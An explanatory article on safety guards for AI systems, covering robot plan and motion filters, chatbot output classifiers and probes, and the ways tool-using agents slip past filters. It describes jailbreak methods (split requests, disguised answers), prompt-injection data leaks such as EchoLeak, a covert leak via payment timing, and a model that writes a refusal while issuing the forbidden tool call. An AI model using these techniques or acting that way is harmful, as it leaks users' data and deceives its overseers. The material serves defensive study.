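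The shield does not let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. If the valve opened at 94, as many as 6 liters could flow in before it was allowed to close, which would fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, because up to 3 could drain away before the valve was allowed to open again.

The method finds such limits automatically by treating the problem as a game against the surroundings, which are assumed to always make the worst move the model permits. The tank game has 602 states. The shield forbids exactly those actions after which the surroundings could force an overflow or an empty tank. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before anything is visibly wrong.

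The proof holds only if the surroundings behave in ways the model allows. If somebody fitted a wider pipe that delivered 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters could flood the room. Removing the shield after training is also unsafe. When a shield corrects the learner's unsafe choices, the learner may never stop making them, because it receives little or no penalty for them.

### Checking a robot's plan

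Language models now plan tasks for robots, and an attacker can trick them into planning harmful actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which is built to stop such plans. Its designer writes a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model reads these rules and the robot's current map, but never the user's prompt, and turns the rules into precise constraints, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. Ordinary code then checks the plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the robot gets a safe plan instead.

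The researchers prompted the planner to cause seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings. Prompts optimized by an automated attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without a guard. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it. All the harmless tasks still ran with RoboGuard on. On a real wheeled robot, the same attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts without the guard and none with it.

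Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. RoboGuard failed when the constraints were wrong, for example because its model did not recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when this model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it did not.

RoboGuard did much worse in a test by another team. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SafeGate, the team's own system; SELP, an earlier rule-based planner; and two language models that simply judged each command.

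| Check | Unsafe commands allowed, of 100 | Safe commands allowed, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

In SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards of a command, and fixed rules then determine whether to allow it, reject it or ask the user. The robot may not proceed if the model finds a hazard for which nobody has written a precaution. In a simulation with 30 hazardous tasks, SafeGate allowed none and RoboGuard allowed 28, including every task that was dangerous because of missing information or the later consequences of the robot's action. SELP caught most of the tasks with dangerous consequences but allowed all ten with missing information. A command can lack safety information without breaking a rule, as in "Bring the bottle to the person" when nobody has said what is in the bottle.

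SafeGate has an advantage on the benchmark because Obi and colleagues designed both. It also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. Still, the gap between 2.3% and 39% shows that a buyer can infer little from a guard's score on one list of dangers about its performance on another. The team reports its tests on a real robot only in general terms, without numbers.

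### Checking each movement

A harmless plan can still end in a collision. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that write programs to control a robot arm. In each of 32 simulated tasks, the arm had to move something without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle. The prompt forbade touching it, and the model repeated the rule in its reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the arm avoided the obstacle in only about 34% of runs.

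The next version took the rule out of the prompt. The model proposes a route as a series of points, and separate code checks whether the gripper, or anything it holds, would enter a box drawn around the obstacle. If so, the model has to plan again before the arm moves. The arm also stops for replanning if it gets closer to the obstacle than expected. Another procedure chooses which side to grasp an object from when the obstacle is right next to it. Together, these changes raised collision avoidance to 91.9% and task success from 50% to 81.2%.

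Other robots use a model trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, with no written route to inspect. For these, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, correct the commanded speed of each joint. Their method uses a function h that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The arm may move only in ways that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

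If h were the distance to the obstacle and α were 2 per second, the arm could approach at up to 1 m/s from 50 centimeters away and up to 0.2 m/s from 10 centimeters away. At the surface, it could not move any closer. At every step, the filter chooses the permitted movement closest to the one the model output. It applies the rule to points across the arm and to whatever the arm is holding.

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark tests, the filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm also completed more tasks. The team also ran the filter on a real arm, with people and objects moving into its path. The mathematical guarantee depends on the motors following their commands closely and the cameras never underestimating an obstacle's size.

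Filters that have to infer danger from images do far worse. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports collision rates of 46% to 72% on two tasks, even with such filters.

A filter can also depend on the model it is supposed to restrain. A gripper has to touch its target, so the filter must know which object not to protect. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the attention of the robot's own model, meaning the part of the image that most influences the robot's next movement. If the model attends to the wrong object, the filter presumably stops protecting that object just as the gripper reaches for it.

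Some guards are designed to let through steps they have flagged as unsafe. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tests a guard on robots that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. The guard blocks a forward step if a depth camera shows less than 5 centimeters of clearance, or if the robot got stuck in the same place before. In simulations where a collision stops the robot, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps and helped the robots reach their goals more often. But after three camera-based vetoes in a row, it lets the next flagged steps through so that the robot does not get trapped. That is reasonable in a simulation, but near people it is usually better to leave the robot trapped than to risk a collision.

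### Safety systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have separated control from safety for decades. The control system continuously adjusts temperatures and pressures to keep them near their targets. A second system, the safety instrumented system, acts only when a reading crosses a limit, by shutting a valve or cutting off the fuel.

The international standard IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be independent enough that a failure of the control system cannot disable it. This usually means separate sensors, computers and valves. If both systems read the same pressure gauge and it stuck at a normal value, the control system would keep heating the vessel and the safety system would not intervene. A plant with separate systems can let an AI model adjust the heating, because the model has no part in the decision to shut it off.

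In 2017, attackers compromised the separate Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the company's network until they reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and installed malicious software, later named Triton, on them from there. The software could have let the attackers disable the plant's protection before causing an accident, but the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

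The safety controllers were separate machines, but the computer that programmed them could be reached from the network. Redundancy designed for random breakdowns gives little protection against an attacker, who can alter every copy at once. Builders of AI systems should therefore check who can change the safety controller's settings, and make sure that neither the model nor any agent it can instruct can do so.

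CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from seven countries. The guidance covers AI in the computers that run physical processes, such as those in industrial plants. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they may be unreliable and can make things up.

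The guidance, which is voluntary, does not rule out AI elsewhere in a plant. It describes simpler predictive models as already running on some local controllers, and language models as used mostly in business offices. It recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the network. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which would make manual control a poor fallback.

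Human involvement suits decisions that can wait, such as setting a new temperature target, but not emergency braking, because a supervisor who took a second to react would need the same 2.5 meters as the slow model.

### Unmeasurable dangers and unsafe stops

A safety controller needs a definition of danger that its sensors can measure, such as a limit on distance, pressure or water level. Sensors usually cannot detect whether a bottle contains medicine or bleach, or whether a hammer is about to be used as a weapon. Designers can add sensors and records. For example, *LabGuard* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, tracks the state of the chemicals as well as the robot's movements. In a test that deliberately provoked unsafe pouring, the filter on movements alone cut the violation score from 2.8 to 0.9, and the full set of checks cut it to 0.6. With the full set, the robot completed the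 task only 40% of the time.

The controller also needs a safe state to fall back on. The bookkeeping assistant can refuse a payment, which leaves the money in the bank. A warehouse robot can usually stand still safely, but not in front of an emergency exit during a fire. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the Boeing 777 falls back on a second way of flying. Without a safe fallback, a switch can detect that the model is about to do something dangerous but has no safer option to switch to.

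## How an output filter for a chatbot is built

Like a robot's safety controller, a chatbot's output filter needs a definition of danger and a safe fallback. The fallback is usually easy, since the chatbot can decline to answer, but danger is harder to define because no sensor measures whether a paragraph is harmful. Somebody has to write down what the chatbot must not say, and the filter has to recognize it in any wording or language, often while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen.

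### Writing the rules

A company can start with filter rules written by another company. Microsoft's filter for the models on its Azure cloud covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each by severity. By default it blocks content of medium or high severity in both prompts and answers, according to Open Exam Prep's *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes a slider for adjusting the threshold in each category. Customers with Microsoft's approval can also turn the filter off, or have it label content without blocking it.

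Filters for hateful, sexual or violent content don't stop the bookkeeping assistant from telling an employee what a colleague earns, so the company has to write its own rule about salaries. The rule needs an exception for the payroll manager, but a filter that reads only text cannot tell who is typing. The assistant's ledger search already leaves out payroll, so the filter is for catching salaries that appear elsewhere, such as in an email.

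For weapons and hacking, the model's developer usually writes the rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how a team at Anthropic did this with a "constitution", a list of content categories in ordinary language. The harmful categories for chemical weapons include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, the filter would refuse a lot of homework. (An overview by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, confuses this constitution with the separate principles Anthropic wrote for Claude's own behavior.)

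Hacking is a difficult subject for such rules because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Mostly allow, but block a large fraction |
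| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

The result in the third row is deliberate. Anthropic set a "safety margin" that lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the filter's false refusals therefore result from Anthropic's choice, and a more accurate judge would remove only some of them.

### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

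The simplest judge is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and anyone who reads it can predict what it will block. OpenAI (2025) still lists blocklists among its guardrails, along with hash-matching, which compares content with the fingerprints of known forbidden material. A list can also cover terms that nobody trained a classifier to detect. In an example from Microsoft Tech Community, a customer's own list blocked a Chinese term in a prompt that the classifiers for hate and self-harm had rated safe.

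But a list only matches words, regardless of their meaning. If the bookkeeping company banned the word "salary", the filter would block "the salary run is on Friday" and let through "Anna takes home 4,100 a month".

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples instead. Perspective API, for instance, scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity. Classifiers reproduce faults in their training data. BlueDot cites a study in which Perspective API was significantly more likely to rate a text as toxic if it was in German.

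Most current filters use a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to judge text. Meta's Llama Guard series was among the first. Llama Guard labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the category it violates. As *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) explains, an operator can also add its own rule to the guard's prompt, such as a ban on any mention of cryptocurrencies, without retraining the model.

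Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) takes this further by turning every rule into a yes-or-no question. The bookkeeping company could ask, "Does this answer reveal what an employee earns?" Shieldstral receives the question, some context and the text to judge, which can be a prompt, an answer or both. The software then reads only how strongly the model favors "yes" and "no" as its next word. If those two values are y and n, the score is:

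score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

With y = 2 and n = 0, the score is 0.88. The company chooses the score at which the filter acts, and could set it lower for salaries than for rude jokes.

*FlexGuard* (2026) argues that the plain safe-or-unsafe verdict of earlier guards adapts poorly when operators want different levels of strictness. Developers have tried several solutions. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis-Guard came in Defensive and Permissive versions. Mozilla's documentation for *Qwen3Guard* lists a third verdict, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe.

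Companies publish the weights of these guards, so the bookkeeping company could run one on its own hardware without sending salary data to anyone. The table compares four guards. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Where the rules are | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 8 or 12 billion in recent versions | Built in, or in the prompt | Safe or unsafe, with the category |
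| Qwen3Guard | Qwen | 4 billion in one version | Built in | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion in one version | One or more written policies in the prompt | A verdict under each policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | A question in the prompt | A score from 0 to 1 |

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tested the model with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The test is demanding, and it is realistic because most companies have more than one rule.

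A guard model's size is a poor guide to its quality. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard had the highest recall, the share of harmful texts caught, at 83.97%. Larger models, including Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, caught as few as 25%. But a guard that flagged everything would have 100% recall, so a buyer also needs to know how often each guard blocks harmless text. The models that follow written policies might also do better with a policy written for the job.

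### The first Constitutional Classifiers

For the January 2025 version of Anthropic's system, Sharma and colleagues turned written rules into a trained filter. They started with a language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and used it to write questions covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model also generated new attacks. The researchers included harmless material from other sources so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like.

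Because the training data is synthetic, Anthropic did not have to wait for real attacks to collect it. When a new threat appears, the team can add a category to the constitution, generate examples of it and retrain the filter.

The system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the share of successful jailbreaks in automated tests fell from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made the product useless. The team then expanded the list of harmless categories, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

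The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The constitution in that test covered only chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

If an employee asks, "Does Anna earn 4,100 a month?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's right," a filter that checks only answers will miss the disclosure of Anna's salary, because the figure appears only in the question.

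Attackers can exploit this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in its first system. First, an attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text and have the model put them back together, so the prompt classifier did not detect the request. Second, an attacker could tell the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones. A classifier without access to the prompt could not always identify what the words stood for.

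Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The change more than halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses. It also increased the filter's computation by 50%, because the prompt classifier was larger than the answer classifier and now had to process every answer as well.

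Disguising an answer also makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Each question has four options, so the lower figure is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and anyone following that model's instructions in a laboratory would get a lot wrong. But one disguise reduced accuracy much less than the other, so attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

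### Judging an answer while it streams

A filter that checks the complete answer has the most context, but the user must either wait for the check or see the text before it finishes. Chatbots normally display each token as the model produces it, so many filters have to check unfinished answers.

In Anthropic's first system, the answer classifier estimated after every token how likely the *finished* answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate exceeded a threshold. A cut could not be reversed, even if the next sentence would have shown that the answer was harmless. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training. They first trained the classifier on its current estimate at each token, then gradually replaced this with the highest estimate so far, because a single estimate above the threshold is enough to end the answer. This discouraged high estimates before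 there was good evidence of harm.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) also favors forecasting. Many streaming guards are trained to find the exact point where an answer becomes harmful, so someone has to label that point in the training data. The paper's system, StreamGuard, does not need these labels because it predicts from a partial answer whether the rest will be harmful.

Other designers doubt that single tokens are a good unit to check. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking fragments of sentences leads to unstable verdicts, false alarms and many calls to the guard. SentGuard checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only the sentences that pass.

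Microsoft offers a faster but riskier asynchronous mode, in which the filter checks the text while it streams. Microsoft guarantees that the warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or around 170 English words. That delay may be tolerable for an insult, but 170 words are enough to list the salaries of a whole department, so the bookkeeping company should hold back each sentence until the filter has checked it.

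Whatever unit of text the filter checks, someone has to test that a flag actually stops the stream. During tests of Anthropic's first system, the classifiers flagged the answers to one attack, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the attacker after each flag. As a result, the attack seemed to defeat the classifiers completely.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Nearly all conversations with a chatbot are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second, which decides whether to refuse.

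If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's price as 1:

cost = 0.333 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or about 77%.

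The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the rest, less than the 2.3 the formula predicts from these rounded figures.

A cascade also makes the first stage's false alarms less harmful. When the first stage flags a harmless question, Anthropic runs one more check and the user still gets an answer. The first stage can therefore flag exchanges much more readily than a classifier whose flags lead straight to a refusal. It needs to, because the second stage only checks the exchanges that the first one flags.

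Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar two-tier system, in which a fast first classifier determines only whether the content relates to biology. This is easier than detecting jailbreak attempts, as Anthropic's first stage tries to do, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second tier.

### A probe inside the model

The first stage accounts for most of the cost. To reduce that cost, Anthropic replaced the stage with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the chatbot's model has already made.

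As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the whole conversation so far and are normally discarded. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wᵀψₜ is the sum of each activation times its weight. Anthropic's probe uses the activations from all layers because using fewer made it less accurate.

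The score for a single token is unreliable. A harmless answer can contain one token that happens to produce a very high value, and one flag is enough to interrupt the answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores, zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b, over a window of 16 tokens before applying σ:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +12. That one token alone would give a probability of harm of almost 1, but the average score is −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05, so the answer continues. In a harmful passage, most of the tokens should score high. If all 16 score +3, the probability is about 0.95. In practice, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

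This averaging works better for long weapon-making instructions than for a leaked salary, which may take up only two or three tokens.

Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then rate the opening harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer drew a heavy one. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both.

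A probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. On a set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

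Some outside evidence suggests that probes can compete with guard models. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. The probe scored 83.5% on the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark, compared with 76.8% to 81.9% for three guard models. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, in the middle of a range from 71.8% to 89.9%. It ran in under a millisecond, while published figures for guard models range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

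Khatri and colleagues present the probe as a defense against adversarial prompts, but they used only the plain prompts from the one dataset that marks adversarial prompts separately. They also took the guard models' scores from other papers. The study therefore supports the claim that probes are fast and fairly accurate, but offers little evidence that they withstand attackers.

Only whoever runs a model can read its activations. OpenAI, which runs its own models, added activation classifiers for hacking requests with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the bookkeeping company rents its model from a provider, it can't read the activations and will have to use a separate guard.

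### The 2026 system

Anthropic's January 2026 system combines a probe with a separate exchange classifier. The probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agree with each other more often, so adding a second one helps less.

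The cascade formula shows why this takes so little compute. If the probe uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, the filter uses 0.055 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, compared with 0.433 before. This reduction of about 8 times matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. The next table gives their results for all four designs, with the older design's compute set at 100.

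| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

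The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the system ran in the background without blocking conversations. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 it received. Some of the exchanges it flagged may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the rate of false refusals could be below 0.05%.

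Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a different sample, an older model and a different constitution. In the table, where the designs are easier to compare, refusals fell by only about a third from the older design, and the plain two-stage cascade had even fewer refusals. The reduction in compute is a more convincing achievement than the drop in refusals.

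### What happens after a flag

A flag usually leads to a refusal. On Azure, a flagged prompt produces an error message, and a flagged answer breaks off with a note that the filter ended it. The customer still pays for the text the model already produced. If the customer has set the filter only to label content, the customer's own program handles the flag, for example by sending the content to a person for review.

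When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it instead. Opus 5 cannot give a would-be attacker as much help, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, which makes a false alarm less annoying.

Anthropic relied heavily on this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of its tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are far above 0.05%, partly because benchmarks contain more difficult science than everyday chats, and partly because the rules, which affect a filter's refusal rate as much as its technology does, were much broader.

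In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote those rules with advice from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

A filter can also alter a request or an answer instead of blocking it. The bookkeeping assistant could replace a salary with a note that it has removed the figure, and nobody would be misled. But a filter could also make changes secretly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's original plan to modify the prompt or steer the model's activations without telling the user, for certain requests about developing advanced AI models. Users would have had no way to distinguish a deliberately weakened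 answer from an ordinary bad one. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after an angry reaction.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a monitor that can pause a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review the action before it continues. When a program is using the model, the task stops. Asking the user makes sense if the model has made a mistake, but a malicious user would approve the action. For misuse, OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, on classifiers and on later detection of suspicious accounts.

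It is hard to tell from published figures how much protection OpenAI's classifiers add, because the jailbreak results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the model without the filters used in the product.

Some misuse shows only across many conversations, because each question looks harmless by itself. Microsoft therefore monitors how customers use its service in addition to filtering individual exchanges. OpenAI combines warning signs from separate conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. At the bookkeeping company, somebody could read the flagged chats once a week and look for patterns, such as an employee asking about a different colleague's pay every day. That employee is probably compiling a list, although a single question of this kind may just be curiosity.

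## Where output filters fail once the chatbot can use tools

The bookkeeping company's salary filter checks only what the assistant writes to employees, so payments never pass through it. The company could run the same guard model on tool calls as well, but *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that guards trained mostly on unsafe messages do poorly on records of agents at work. Harmful content can usually be recognized by its wording, but a tool call with harmless wording may still be unsafe because it doesn't fit the tool, the user's permission or the source of the instruction.

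The chat can even misrepresent what the agent is doing. According to *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a model may write a refusal and still issue the forbidden tool call. An employee could read "I can't pay this without approval" while the payment is going through, and a filter on the chat would not block that sentence.

### Ordinary words, wrong target

Fokou uses two commands to explain why classifying content is not enough for agents. Deleting a temporary file is routine, but deleting a configuration file can stop a whole system from working. The commands differ only in the file name, and neither name sounds dangerous.

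Whether the command "pay invoice 2291" is correct depends on the ledger, which a text filter doesn't read. If a chatbot sends the command on Monday and again on Tuesday, the first payment is correct, but the second pays Harlow Paper again for the same invoice. Instructions for making a nerve agent are different, because most of what makes them dangerous is in the text itself.

### Text that acts when a program displays it

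Some text triggers an action as soon as it appears on the screen. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, phrased like an ordinary business request. Later the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's program immediately tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything, and the request sent the data out.

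Three protections failed. A classifier for planted instructions missed the email because it seemed to address a human reader. A filter on Copilot's answers removed outside links only if they were written in the usual notation. The browser could load images only from listed domains, but one Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, a strong word for an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out.

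Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it uses fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data, as well as trying to detect planted instructions. An instruction that escapes detection can therefore still achieve nothing. The bookkeeping company's chat window applies the same kind of limit by displaying only plain text.

Data can also leak without appearing in any text. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can observe whether an agent calls a tool learns one bit of information. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the assistant to pay today if the account holds more than 100,000 euros and tomorrow if it doesn't. The supplier would learn from the payment date whether the balance is above that amount, and a filter would find no suspicious text.

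### A payment that has already left

A year after EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis disclosed a similar flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The attack needed a single click on a genuine Microsoft link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Copilot had a safeguard that turned any image or link in an answer into inert text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image and sent the data by the time the safeguard started. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too and reports no malicious use.

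Cutting off a chatbot halfway through a dangerous recipe still does some good, because the reader gets only half the recipe. But a bank transfer cannot be partly completed, so unless the bank holds payments, a filter that flags the transfer one second after it is sent is as useless as one that flags it the next day.

Common software makes this mistake easy. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes an input check that by default runs at the same time as the model. This saves time, but the agent may already have used its tools when the check fails. The toolkit then stops the agent, but this does not reverse any payments the agent has already made. Developers can make the model wait for the check, and they should do so for an assistant that pays bills.

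The toolkit's output check can't help here either, because it runs on the agent's final answer, after all the tool calls. At the bookkeeping company, it would inspect the sentence "Done, Harlow Paper has been paid" after the payment had already been made.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Suppose any employee may ask the assistant for spending totals, but only the finance staff may know what each supplier charges. One employee asks how much the company spent on paper last year. In a separate chat, a colleague asks for the same total without Harlow Paper. Both answers are allowed, but the two employees can subtract one from the other to learn what Harlow charged.

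*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) calls this kind of result a compositional authorization failure: every action passes its own check, but the combination breaks the policy. When all the actions belong to one run of the agent, a monitor with a record of the whole run could in principle catch the violation. But some policies, like the rule about suppliers' prices, restrict *sets* of runs. A monitor that checks each run separately cannot enforce those, however good it is, because the violation appears only when runs are compared. None of the six guardrails that the paper surveys compares runs.

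Microsoft advises developers to assess chains of tool calls within one run and block the risky ones. The bookkeeping company can deal with the two chats more simply by having the ledger tool offer totals only for fixed categories, so that nobody can ask for a total with one supplier left out.

### Output that another program reads

A spreadsheet program may calculate a strange string of symbols that a person would probably ignore. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a flaw of this kind in a financial product that edits spreadsheets without asking for approval. Planted text could lead Ramp's assistant to insert formulas that sent requests to outside servers. Ramp told PromptArmor that it had resolved the problem on 16 March 2026.

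The bookkeeping assistant could cause the same trouble if an employee asked for the overdue invoices as a spreadsheet. It would copy the suppliers' names from their invoices, and a dishonest supplier could put a formula in place of its name. The salary filter would let the formula through because it contains no salary. The code that creates the file can prevent this by storing every cell as plain text.

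Agents also send output to each other, and a filter on the chat doesn't check those messages. Jing and colleagues note that one compromised agent can use them to instruct the rest. In OpenAI's toolkit, output checks run only on the last agent in a workflow, so if the assistant hands its findings to a records agent that then answers the employee, the output check doesn't cover the handover.

The toolkit has separate checks for tool calls, but they do not cover some built-in tools, including the command line. OpenAI advises developers to use output checks for the final text, tool checks for a call's arguments and results, and human approval before edits, cancellations and shell commands.

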